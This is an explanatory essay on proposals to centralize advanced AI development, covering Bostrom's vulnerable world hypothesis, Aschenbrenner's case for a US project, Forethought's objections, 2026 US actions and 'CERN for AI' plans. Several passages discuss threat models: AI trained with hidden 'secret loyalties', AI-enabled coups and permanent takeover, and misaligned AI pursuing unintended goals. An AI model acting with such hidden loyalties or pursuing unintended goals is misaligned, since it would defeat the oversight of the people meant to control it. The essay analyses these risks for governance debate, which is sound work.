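# Should advanced AI be centralized in a government or an international consortium?

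## What centralizing AI means, and Bostrom's argument from dangerous inventions

Competing private companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems. Some writers think that one government, or a group of governments, should build or control them instead. They are mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform about as well as capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would be much more capable than the best humans across nearly all fields. The dispute has spread well beyond specialists. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wanted it out of the hands of "oligarchs". A few months earlier, Adam Thierer had opposed government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial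 Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central political control.

Centralization here means training the most capable AI in a single project. A government that licenses or tests several competing developers does not centralize in this sense, however strict its rules.

Proposals to centralize AI differ in what the single project would control. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A project might do all the training and then pass the finished model to several companies to sell, or it might keep the model and decide alone who may use it. A government might also own only the data centres and rent computing power to rival developers. That falls short of centralization, but the government could still cut off any developer that rents from it.

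One state can control advanced AI through a national project, in which it owns the laboratory or directs companies through contracts. Several states can also share control through a consortium, which sometimes includes companies as members. Nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership or effective control to the state, is one way to start a national project.

A monopoly on AGI would require the power to stop others from building it, at home and abroad. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory after which several AI proposals are named, has no such power over accelerators. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought considers an intermediate case, in which western efforts merge into one project. Such a merger would not by itself stop a Chinese project. Forethought found the merits very unclear and tentatively guessed that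 merging would do harm by increasing the risk of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that rivals, courts or voters can no longer check.

### The urn and the hypothesis

The broadest argument for strong central control comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, that is mostly not about AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

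Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, nobody knew that a bomb would be so hard to build. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep the method secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread it. If nuclear physics were banned, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and foreign scientists would find the method on their own. After a few cities were destroyed, the state might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot, and Bostrom considers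 this the optimistic scenario.

Bostrom's hypothesis generalizes from this case. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly today's world order, and Bostrom gives it three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people well enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake. Third, people have varied motives. Many actors want money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to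 themselves.

Bostrom also defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Devastation in this sense is still much less severe than extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know when harm is bad enough that people who dislike surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them.

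He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Illustration | How devastation comes about | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out | Preventive policing, plus global governance where a state refuses to police |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage | Global governance |
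| 2b | "Worse global warming": a climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A great many actors each do slight damage because it pays | Global governance, with heavier policing in some cases |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Well-coordinated people with no bad intent miss a hidden risk | Caution by the first developer, provided that no careless ones follow |

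The more destructive a Type 1 technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if a year's work let them release a pathogen that kills billions, civilization probably would not last long. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 makes Type 0 seem less far-fetched. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

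### Why policing and world governance remain

Bostrom thinks trying to avoid dangerous inventions by halting technological development is hopeless, because inventive activity would have to nearly stop everywhere. He also thinks a halt would be ruinous if it worked, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He prefers selective restraint. He would discourage work such as laser isotope separation, which could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce, and speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This would gain time, but it would not solve cases where protection stays much harder to build than the weapon.

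Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. Censoring a discovery does not stop other people from making it again. The certainty of getting caught also does not deter everyone in what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Changing people's motives may do little to reduce the risk, because enough potential attackers could remain. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which makes about 8,000 people worldwide. He also supposes that a new weapon with which an average person could kill at least a million might, with roughly equal likelihood, allow that person to kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. Even if each attacker killed only one million, about 1,200 successful attackers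 would be enough to pass the 15 per cent mark. If the residual were halved, 4,000 people would remain, so the halving would save civilization only if the number of attackers needed to devastate it were between 4,000 and 8,000. If the uncertainty about that number is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from one attacker to 8,000, the probability that it falls in this range is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction in Type 1 risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

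Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, unsupported by survey or crime data, and his calculation assumes that all 8,000 people could carry out an attack and would succeed. If only one in a hundred succeeded, his conclusion would still hold if each of those 80 people killed a hundred million, but not if each killed ten million.

Better motives help more when only a handful of states hold the dangerous capability, because a change in even a few states' motives could matter. They help less in Type 2b. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of under 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If greater altruism raised that threshold from 1 to 2 per cent, it would avert disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

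That leaves preventive policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name for a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies the wearer's actions in real time, and "freedom officers" review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

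Whether the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP depends on how GDP is measured. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people, $140 each would have come to $1.08 trillion, which is below 1 per cent only if world GDP exceeds $108 trillion. World GDP was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, making the cost 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP was above $130 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent. By 2025, growth and inflation had raised GDP at market rates to roughly $115 trillion, and the cost for 8.2 billion people was almost exactly 1 per cent. Market rates seem the fairer measure for most of the equipment, because cameras and servers trade at world prices. The choice of measure matters little, though, because the $140 is a hypothetical figure rather than an estimate of what the system would cost.

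Domestic policing doesn't restrain states themselves, and it fails if one state opts out. Where a single misuse could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it unacceptable for any state to refuse the necessary surveillance, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy. He therefore sees a need for global governance strong enough to compel states to comply. He also wants much of the machinery ready in advance. The Cold War powers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet after decades of effort they had disarmed only partly. If someone posted a dangerous recipe online, there might be only hours or days to respond. He admits that a surveillance system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

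### The limits Bostrom sets

Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, though many readers have taken it for a programme. The reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He leaves that question open, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He discusses the downsides only in a short passage, which mentions despots secure against rebellion, enforced conformity and a world government permanently captured by a pernicious ideology, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. The first steps he suggests include tighter oversight of biotechnology laboratories and their suppliers.

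Bostrom does not propose a government AI project in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", and when he turned to AI companies in 2025, he proposed shared ownership of them. The paper lists AI, biological weapons and swarms of killer drones as possible sources of a "safe first strike" problem. A note describes a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose the lead to someone more reckless. One passage does lean towards centralization. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. In a note, he adds that an actor with that much power presumably already amounts to a weak or latent world government.

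### Objections, and the replies open to Bostrom

Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", that even in the semi-anarchic condition, people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable. He also observes that an invention's danger depends partly on what else a society has. Fire, for example, is much easier to live with where there are firefighters and fire-retardant materials. Bostrom's account allows for this, since he considers a vulnerability closed once protection becomes reasonably affordable. The testing problem is more serious, because Bostrom scales the case for surveillance to the probability of the hypothesis, and nobody has a method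 for setting that probability.

Nielsen still takes the hypothesis seriously. He calls the Panopticon an extreme solution and asks whether designers could instead build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of liberty. Bostrom sketches a similar idea, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, but neither idea has a working design.

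Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, accepts for the sake of argument that black balls exist but still rejects a world surveillance state as the remedy. He argues that if the urn also holds an antidote to every black ball, as with vaccines for viruses, then wider and faster research makes it more likely that the antidote is found in time. The rulers of a world surveillance state would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and would have reasons to suppress useful inventions and seek destructive ones for themselves.

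The part about antidotes assumes what Bostrom doubts, since the lasting vulnerabilities in his account are those where destruction keeps its advantage even at technological maturity. Inventing a vaccine also doesn't ensure that everyone gets vaccinated. Tabarrok's point about rulers is harder to answer. Bostrom replies, in effect, that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting. That may be right, but he says little about what would make the people in charge stick to their task.

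In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković wants to add to Bostrom's framework rather than refute it. He objects to the urn's randomness and wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid drawing the black balls. Bostrom does allow for clues to a ball's colour. But a good map of undiscovered weapons would put its makers in Szilard's position, and someone would still have to stop people from developing those weapons.

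Ćirković also fears that surveillance would create more of the people it aims to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist whose suffering in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence, even with the scholarship on totalitarianism he also cites. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the worry, because if halving the residual cuts Type 1 risk by less than a tenth, doubling it raises that risk by about as little.

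*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023) makes a more political objection, warning that emergency measures in humanity's name may serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Ćirković lists Hobson and Corry among those who misunderstand Bostrom, because Bostrom ties the severity of the measures to the size of the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper overall, but the objection still applies to the passage about a dominant superpower, where Bostrom says outright that the capacity to stabilize need not work by fully legitimate means.

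### From the hypothesis to a single AI project

Suppose the hypothesis is true. Getting from there to one AI project takes further premises, and Bostrom does not set out to defend them.

For the argument to apply, advanced AI would have to be a black ball, or put black balls within many people's reach. That is plausible, and it could happen in different ways. If anyone with the weights of a capable model could use it to design a pandemic pathogen, that would be a Type 1 vulnerability. The race in Bostrom's note is a Type 2a vulnerability. A lone developer who wrongly believed a superintelligence was safe would cause a Type 0 disaster.

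The case for centralization depends heavily on which of these dangers one fears most. Keeping the weights in one place helps against wide misuse as long as nobody steals them, and a single project with no rivals has nobody to race. In a Type 0 case, where the danger is a hidden error, even perfectly coordinated people go ahead, so centralization helps only if the project uses the time it gains to find the error. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) supports the value of that time, warning that key safety problems might need years or decades of work and that developers in a race would solve only the easiest. Having fewer AGI projects doesn't necessarily mean fewer draws from the urn, since one large project can train many systems and rivals often copy each other's methods.

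Bostrom's argument supports centralizing AI only if milder measures would also fail. The capacities he lists include regulating "development races and deployment of potential black-ball technologies", which a regulator could in principle do with licences, inspections and security rules while several developers continue their work. Defensive technology might also close some of the gaps. The hypothesis doesn't imply that the remedy is joint training in one laboratory.

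A centralized project must also be the only one. If it cannot stop foreign rivals, it is just another competitor in the race, possibly a faster one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways explosive growth might lead to global government. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger institutions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the related possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. A project that relies on dominance gains the power to exclude others only after it has succeeded, so that power offers no protection during the race.

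Last, whoever runs the project must be less dangerous than the thing it prevents. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this. In a note, he imagines a highly centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that could replace human workers. Rulers could then kill much of their own population without fearing revolt or economic collapse. He classes this as a special case of Type 2a, though he thinks the rulers' motives for such killing would often weaken as well. A bad outcome might also be hard to undo. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the constitution of a world government could last for an extremely long time, because there would be no competing states and AI could help entrench it. But even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralized development may make high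 safety standards harder to coordinate.

A successful project would not settle Bostrom's original question either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open problem how much intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be needed to keep the world stable after a US national project had won. It suggests that the winners could leave this question to "future superintelligent AI systems".

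## The case for a US government project

The best-known case for a US government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this claim descriptive, since he expects it to come true whether people like it or not. He also argues that the project is the "only sane" choice, because no start-up can handle superintelligence.

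The claim that the government will take charge of AGI needs separate support from the claim that it should. The government could take charge and do it badly, as Aschenbrenner admits, or it could leave AGI to the companies when it ought to step in.

### The project Aschenbrenner expects

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and then very fast. In early 2020 many officials played down Covid, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of government research money, and the full effort to build a bomb started only in December 1941. With AI, the event that prompts the government to act might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have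 infiltrated the leading laboratories.

Aschenbrenner thinks all this could happen without outright nationalization. The labs would "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) merge and form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He likens the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But those companies compete with each other, and buying AI from rival labs in the same way would not centralize it. The plan produces a single project only if the labs merge, and he defers the details of the merger.

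Aschenbrenner proposes that allies join a coalition of democracies, modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. Countries outside the coalition, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Companies could return to civilian work once the world had stabilized, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain who would decide that the danger had passed.

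In their Forethought paper comparing one western project with several, Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a merger is inevitable. They agree that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers. But if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both still cover their costs. They also expect the government to get heavily involved for security reasons, but think it could do so through ordinary contracts and partnerships.

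### Theft

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies the project. If someone steals the weights of a superintelligence, the thief's safety precautions matter as much as the developer's, and he thinks a private company probably can't withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of these measures. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation report that partly supports him. RAND found that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

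But the government could give that help to several companies, or require all of them to meet a high standard. Davidson and Hadshar, who say they are not security experts, expect a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and access to the best government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and might provoke more serious attacks before its defences were ready. They conclude that centralizing is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would try harder.

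Some arithmetic supports Aschenbrenner here. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If it had the same chance at each of three companies with independent defences, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If splitting its effort cut its chance at each company to one in three, it would still succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time. The three companies would be as safe as the single project only if the chance at each fell to about 21 per cent. This assumes that any of the three models would meet the agency's needs, which is less likely if one company is far ahead.

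In October 2026 the FBI arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI, reportedly a Saudi national, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). So the threat of espionage is real and doesn't come only from China. But OpenAI discovered this spy while it was still an independent company, though nobody knows how many others it has missed.

### Slowing down while racing China

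Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose safety tests give ambiguous results. Its leaders are deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions. He also argues that competing companies could "spend some of our lead" on safety only if they all agreed to, and that at least one would probably defect. He isn't confident that a government project would handle the situation well, but he thinks start-ups would be less likely to.

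A single project would end racing among western labs, though its own teams might still compete. Forethought argues that this benefit is smaller than it first appears, because regulation might restrain several labs almost as well. Competing labs also have some reasons to do better on safety, for instance by scrutinizing each other's systems or publishing research to look responsible.

Pooling all western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that a project set up to beat China may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. Officials who had asked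 Congress for trillions to win would have to explain why they were pausing. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the project both to win and to slow down when necessary.

After winning, the project would help set up a nonproliferation regime and, if necessary, enforce it. The regime would have to keep Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from getting superintelligent weapons, and Aschenbrenner rejects openly releasing the most capable models for the same reason. To make the regime acceptable to other countries, he would have the US offer them shared benefits and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against those that accept. They would have to trust that promise from a country about to become far stronger than they were.

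### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner writes that without a government project, an AI company's chief executive might gain the power to overthrow the US government. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving many companies their own arsenals. These institutions have lasted for centuries, while AI labs' special governance structures, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

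The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than he makes it sound. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. Gibbons sees the same danger in AI, where the head of a company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. Putting AI under the nuclear chain of command would still leave that decision to one person, the president.

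Gibbons also observes that AI does its harm when people misuse a released model. A chain of command can control a weapon that stays in its silo, but it is much less useful once many people have access to the model, as they would in the civilian phase that Aschenbrenner promises. Aschenbrenner himself concedes that private firms may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his joint venture would be "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard. Secrecy is another problem, since Congress and even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time.

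One of his footnotes weakens the argument further. He writes that a chief executive could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president or project director could do the same, because officers who refuse illegal orders would offer no protection if the orders went to machines instead.

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons a single project would make such a coup easier. First, its leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves, since no western rival would have similar systems or force them to sell their best model. Second, they could more easily give those systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden training to serve a particular person or group, because few people with the skill to detect this would work outside the project. Third, the project would have close ties to the government, so fewer independent institutions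 would stand in the way. If AI were also driving explosive growth, the people who seized the US government might rule permanently, or take over the world.

A well-designed project could guard against this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar trust such rules less than competition, because a monopoly that broke its own access rules would not lose customers to a rival, as a company can when it withholds its best model.

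Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, interviewed experts and worked out some of the missing safeguards. Congress would create a board of technical specialists with the power to refuse new training runs. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a dissenting researcher could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. These provisions are sensible, but they work only while the president and the project's leaders obey them. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make a project obey once it had enormous power.

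Competition has a similar weakness. If one company's AI begins to improve itself rapidly, its rivals may fall too far behind to check it. Davidson and Hadshar propose outside oversight, and requiring labs to give others cheap access to nearly the best models and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for the best ones. But these are government rules too, and a government could drop them. Their case for competition is therefore strongest while the labs are roughly level.

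### One bad system or several attempts

Davidson and Hadshar only tentatively oppose centralizing, and they think good design matters more than the number of projects. They also put the risk of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, and a higher estimate would strengthen the case for centralizing. If centralizing halved a 10 per cent risk, a rise of five percentage points in the risk of permanent dictatorship would cancel the gain, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. If the initial risk were 50 per cent, it would take a rise of 25 points.

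The best objection to their analysis, from a reader of the forum version, uses the same reasoning as Bostrom's urn. Each project that builds AGI might build a misaligned one, and a single misaligned system could be enough for catastrophe. If each project ran an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, three projects would raise the total risk to about 14 per cent, even if they were not racing.

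Forethought's side replied that one responsible lab might also protect everyone, either by finding a way to align AI and sharing it or by producing experimental evidence of danger that made every developer more careful. More projects mean more attempts at this, and a misaligned system might do less harm among powerful aligned ones than it would as a monopoly. Which side is right depends on the balance between attack and defence. Extra projects help if aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, but they add danger if a single system could design a weapon that nobody can stop. Even Forethought's side conceded that superhuman AI might tip the balance towards attack.

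### The legal route

The president might be able to set up a project without buying the companies. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows the president to make firms accept contracts for national defence and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the government would effectively control them. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

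In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the law is settled on moving government orders to the front of the queue, which the government does regularly, but that its power to force a company to take on new work is much more doubtful. Current regulations generally let firms refuse orders for things they don't supply, and courts distrust agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. The government has also barely used the Act's allocation power since it rationed copper and aluminium in the Korean War.

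Hegseth wanted one company to drop some restrictions, but merging several companies would require a much broader reading of the same wording in the Defense Production Act. The Act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, and a merged project would need the researchers to join. Congress last extended the law through September 2026, so any later use depends on another extension.

A threat can work even if the law behind it is weak. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker, who observes that merely having a power may give the government enough leverage to get its way through consultation. Labs might come to merge "voluntarily" in this way. In Anthropic's case, however, the administration apparently dropped the threat and designated the company a supply chain risk, as Lawfare reported. That pushed a leading lab out of military work, when a national project would need to bring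 such labs in.

### What Washington did in 2026

By December 2026, the US government had much more control over advanced AI than when Aschenbrenner wrote. It controlled the release of models but left their training to competing companies.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the same section, which sets up a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, lays the groundwork for mandatory rules. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary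 rulemaking.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the entire public lost access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The legal basis was also weak. A Harvard Law Review blog essay notes that the export category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in 2025. The models became available again on 1 July.

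On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration let the company release the model widely. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the framework was still secret.

This falls well short of a national project. Several companies still train rival models, so they have reasons to race, and each has its own weights to protect. But the government has gained some of the power that Davidson and Hadshar fear. Conner warns in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that under secret rules an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and deny it to the Democrats. The administration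 could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

Other federal efforts have also left the labs separate. Agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research in 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). In October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several chip companies gave the mission $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The same month, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one member to set up incident reporting.

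Aschenbrenner was right that an alarming model would bring in the national security state, and his expectation that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 was about right too. So far, he has been wrong about the form government involvement would take. He dismissed licensing as a "category error", but the United States got something close to it. His forecast of a merged project runs to 2028, so it may still come true, but the events of 2026 fit Davidson and Hadshar's view that a government can involve itself deeply without a merged project.

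### Nationalization without the China argument

Some people who care little about beating China now also support nationalization. Ackerman starts from a draft bill backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He uncharitably reads this as permission to harm fewer people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. He mainly objects that a handful of rich men control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. He adds that the public can't see inside the labs, so it can't tell whether they are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

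After many readers took his column for a bailout plan, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners of AI companies should get nothing, or, in the words of the subtitle, "$20 and bus fare". He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act. But the Act's powers over contracts and supplies don't transfer ownership, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, yet confiscation would put the state in charge of AI, and the public would gain control only if it could control how the government used it.

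Senator Bernie Sanders has a milder plan, a 50 per cent public stake in the large AI companies. The government would get a share of the profits and perhaps votes on company boards, but the companies would keep training separate models. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* also warns about concentrated wealth and power but rejects Sanders's remedy. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, was telling other executives that those who want to nationalize the labs had the momentum.

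Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, opposes all of these proposals. He classifies outright ownership as "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals as "soft", and he noted that Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed such deals with AI companies. He argues that people learn which ideas work when many firms can try them in a market. Under nationalization, he says, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which would harm innovation, national competitiveness and free speech.

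Aschenbrenner admires the private sector but makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks it will be a weapon, so the argument about innovation won't persuade him. If he is right, slower product development is a minor drawback. Thierer's worry about speech is harder to dismiss, since a government that owned the leading models could influence the answers people get from them. He suggests broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry instead. Taxes could address the complaint that a few owners will take most of the profits, but those owners would still decide which models to train.

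## The case for an international consortium

A national project would answer, at best, to one country's voters, but its results would affect people everywhere. Some writers therefore want several governments to share control of a single project, which they often call a "CERN for AI".

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The member states pay for the laboratory and govern it together, and physicists from around the world use it and publish what they find. CERN has few secrets and no monopoly, but some of the AI projects compared to it would need heavy secrecy and a ban on competitors.

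### What the name covers

The plan closest to the original is European. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report for the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposed a public EU laboratory that could compete with American firms. It would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each holding two AI chips, on at most five campuses with 470 megawatts of equipment. They put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. The chips would take €13 billion of that and 3,000 staff another €4.5 billion, with most of the rest going on buildings, cooling and the links between chips. (Their own assumptions imply about €0.9 billion for electricity, not the €1.5 billion they list, but they understate the links by about as much, so the total holds.)

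*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's follow-up, acknowledges that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. The think tank doesn't expect Europe to outspend such rivals. It wants the laboratory to back three to ten neglected lines of research, in the hope that one leads to AI people can trust. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU public partnership, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among its first members. It would pool Europe's efforts, but American and Chinese companies would carry on as before, so the world would have one more AI developer.

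In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a limit, which the paper suggested setting at 10²⁴ computing operations. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs, member states would check on each other, and countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips. Juijn and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4, which was already on sale, took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly ten times the proposed limit.

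MAGIC would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and go further only after proving them safe. Specialized AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could develop freely elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. They also admit that the limit on computing power would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less, which would give inspectors more machines to watch.

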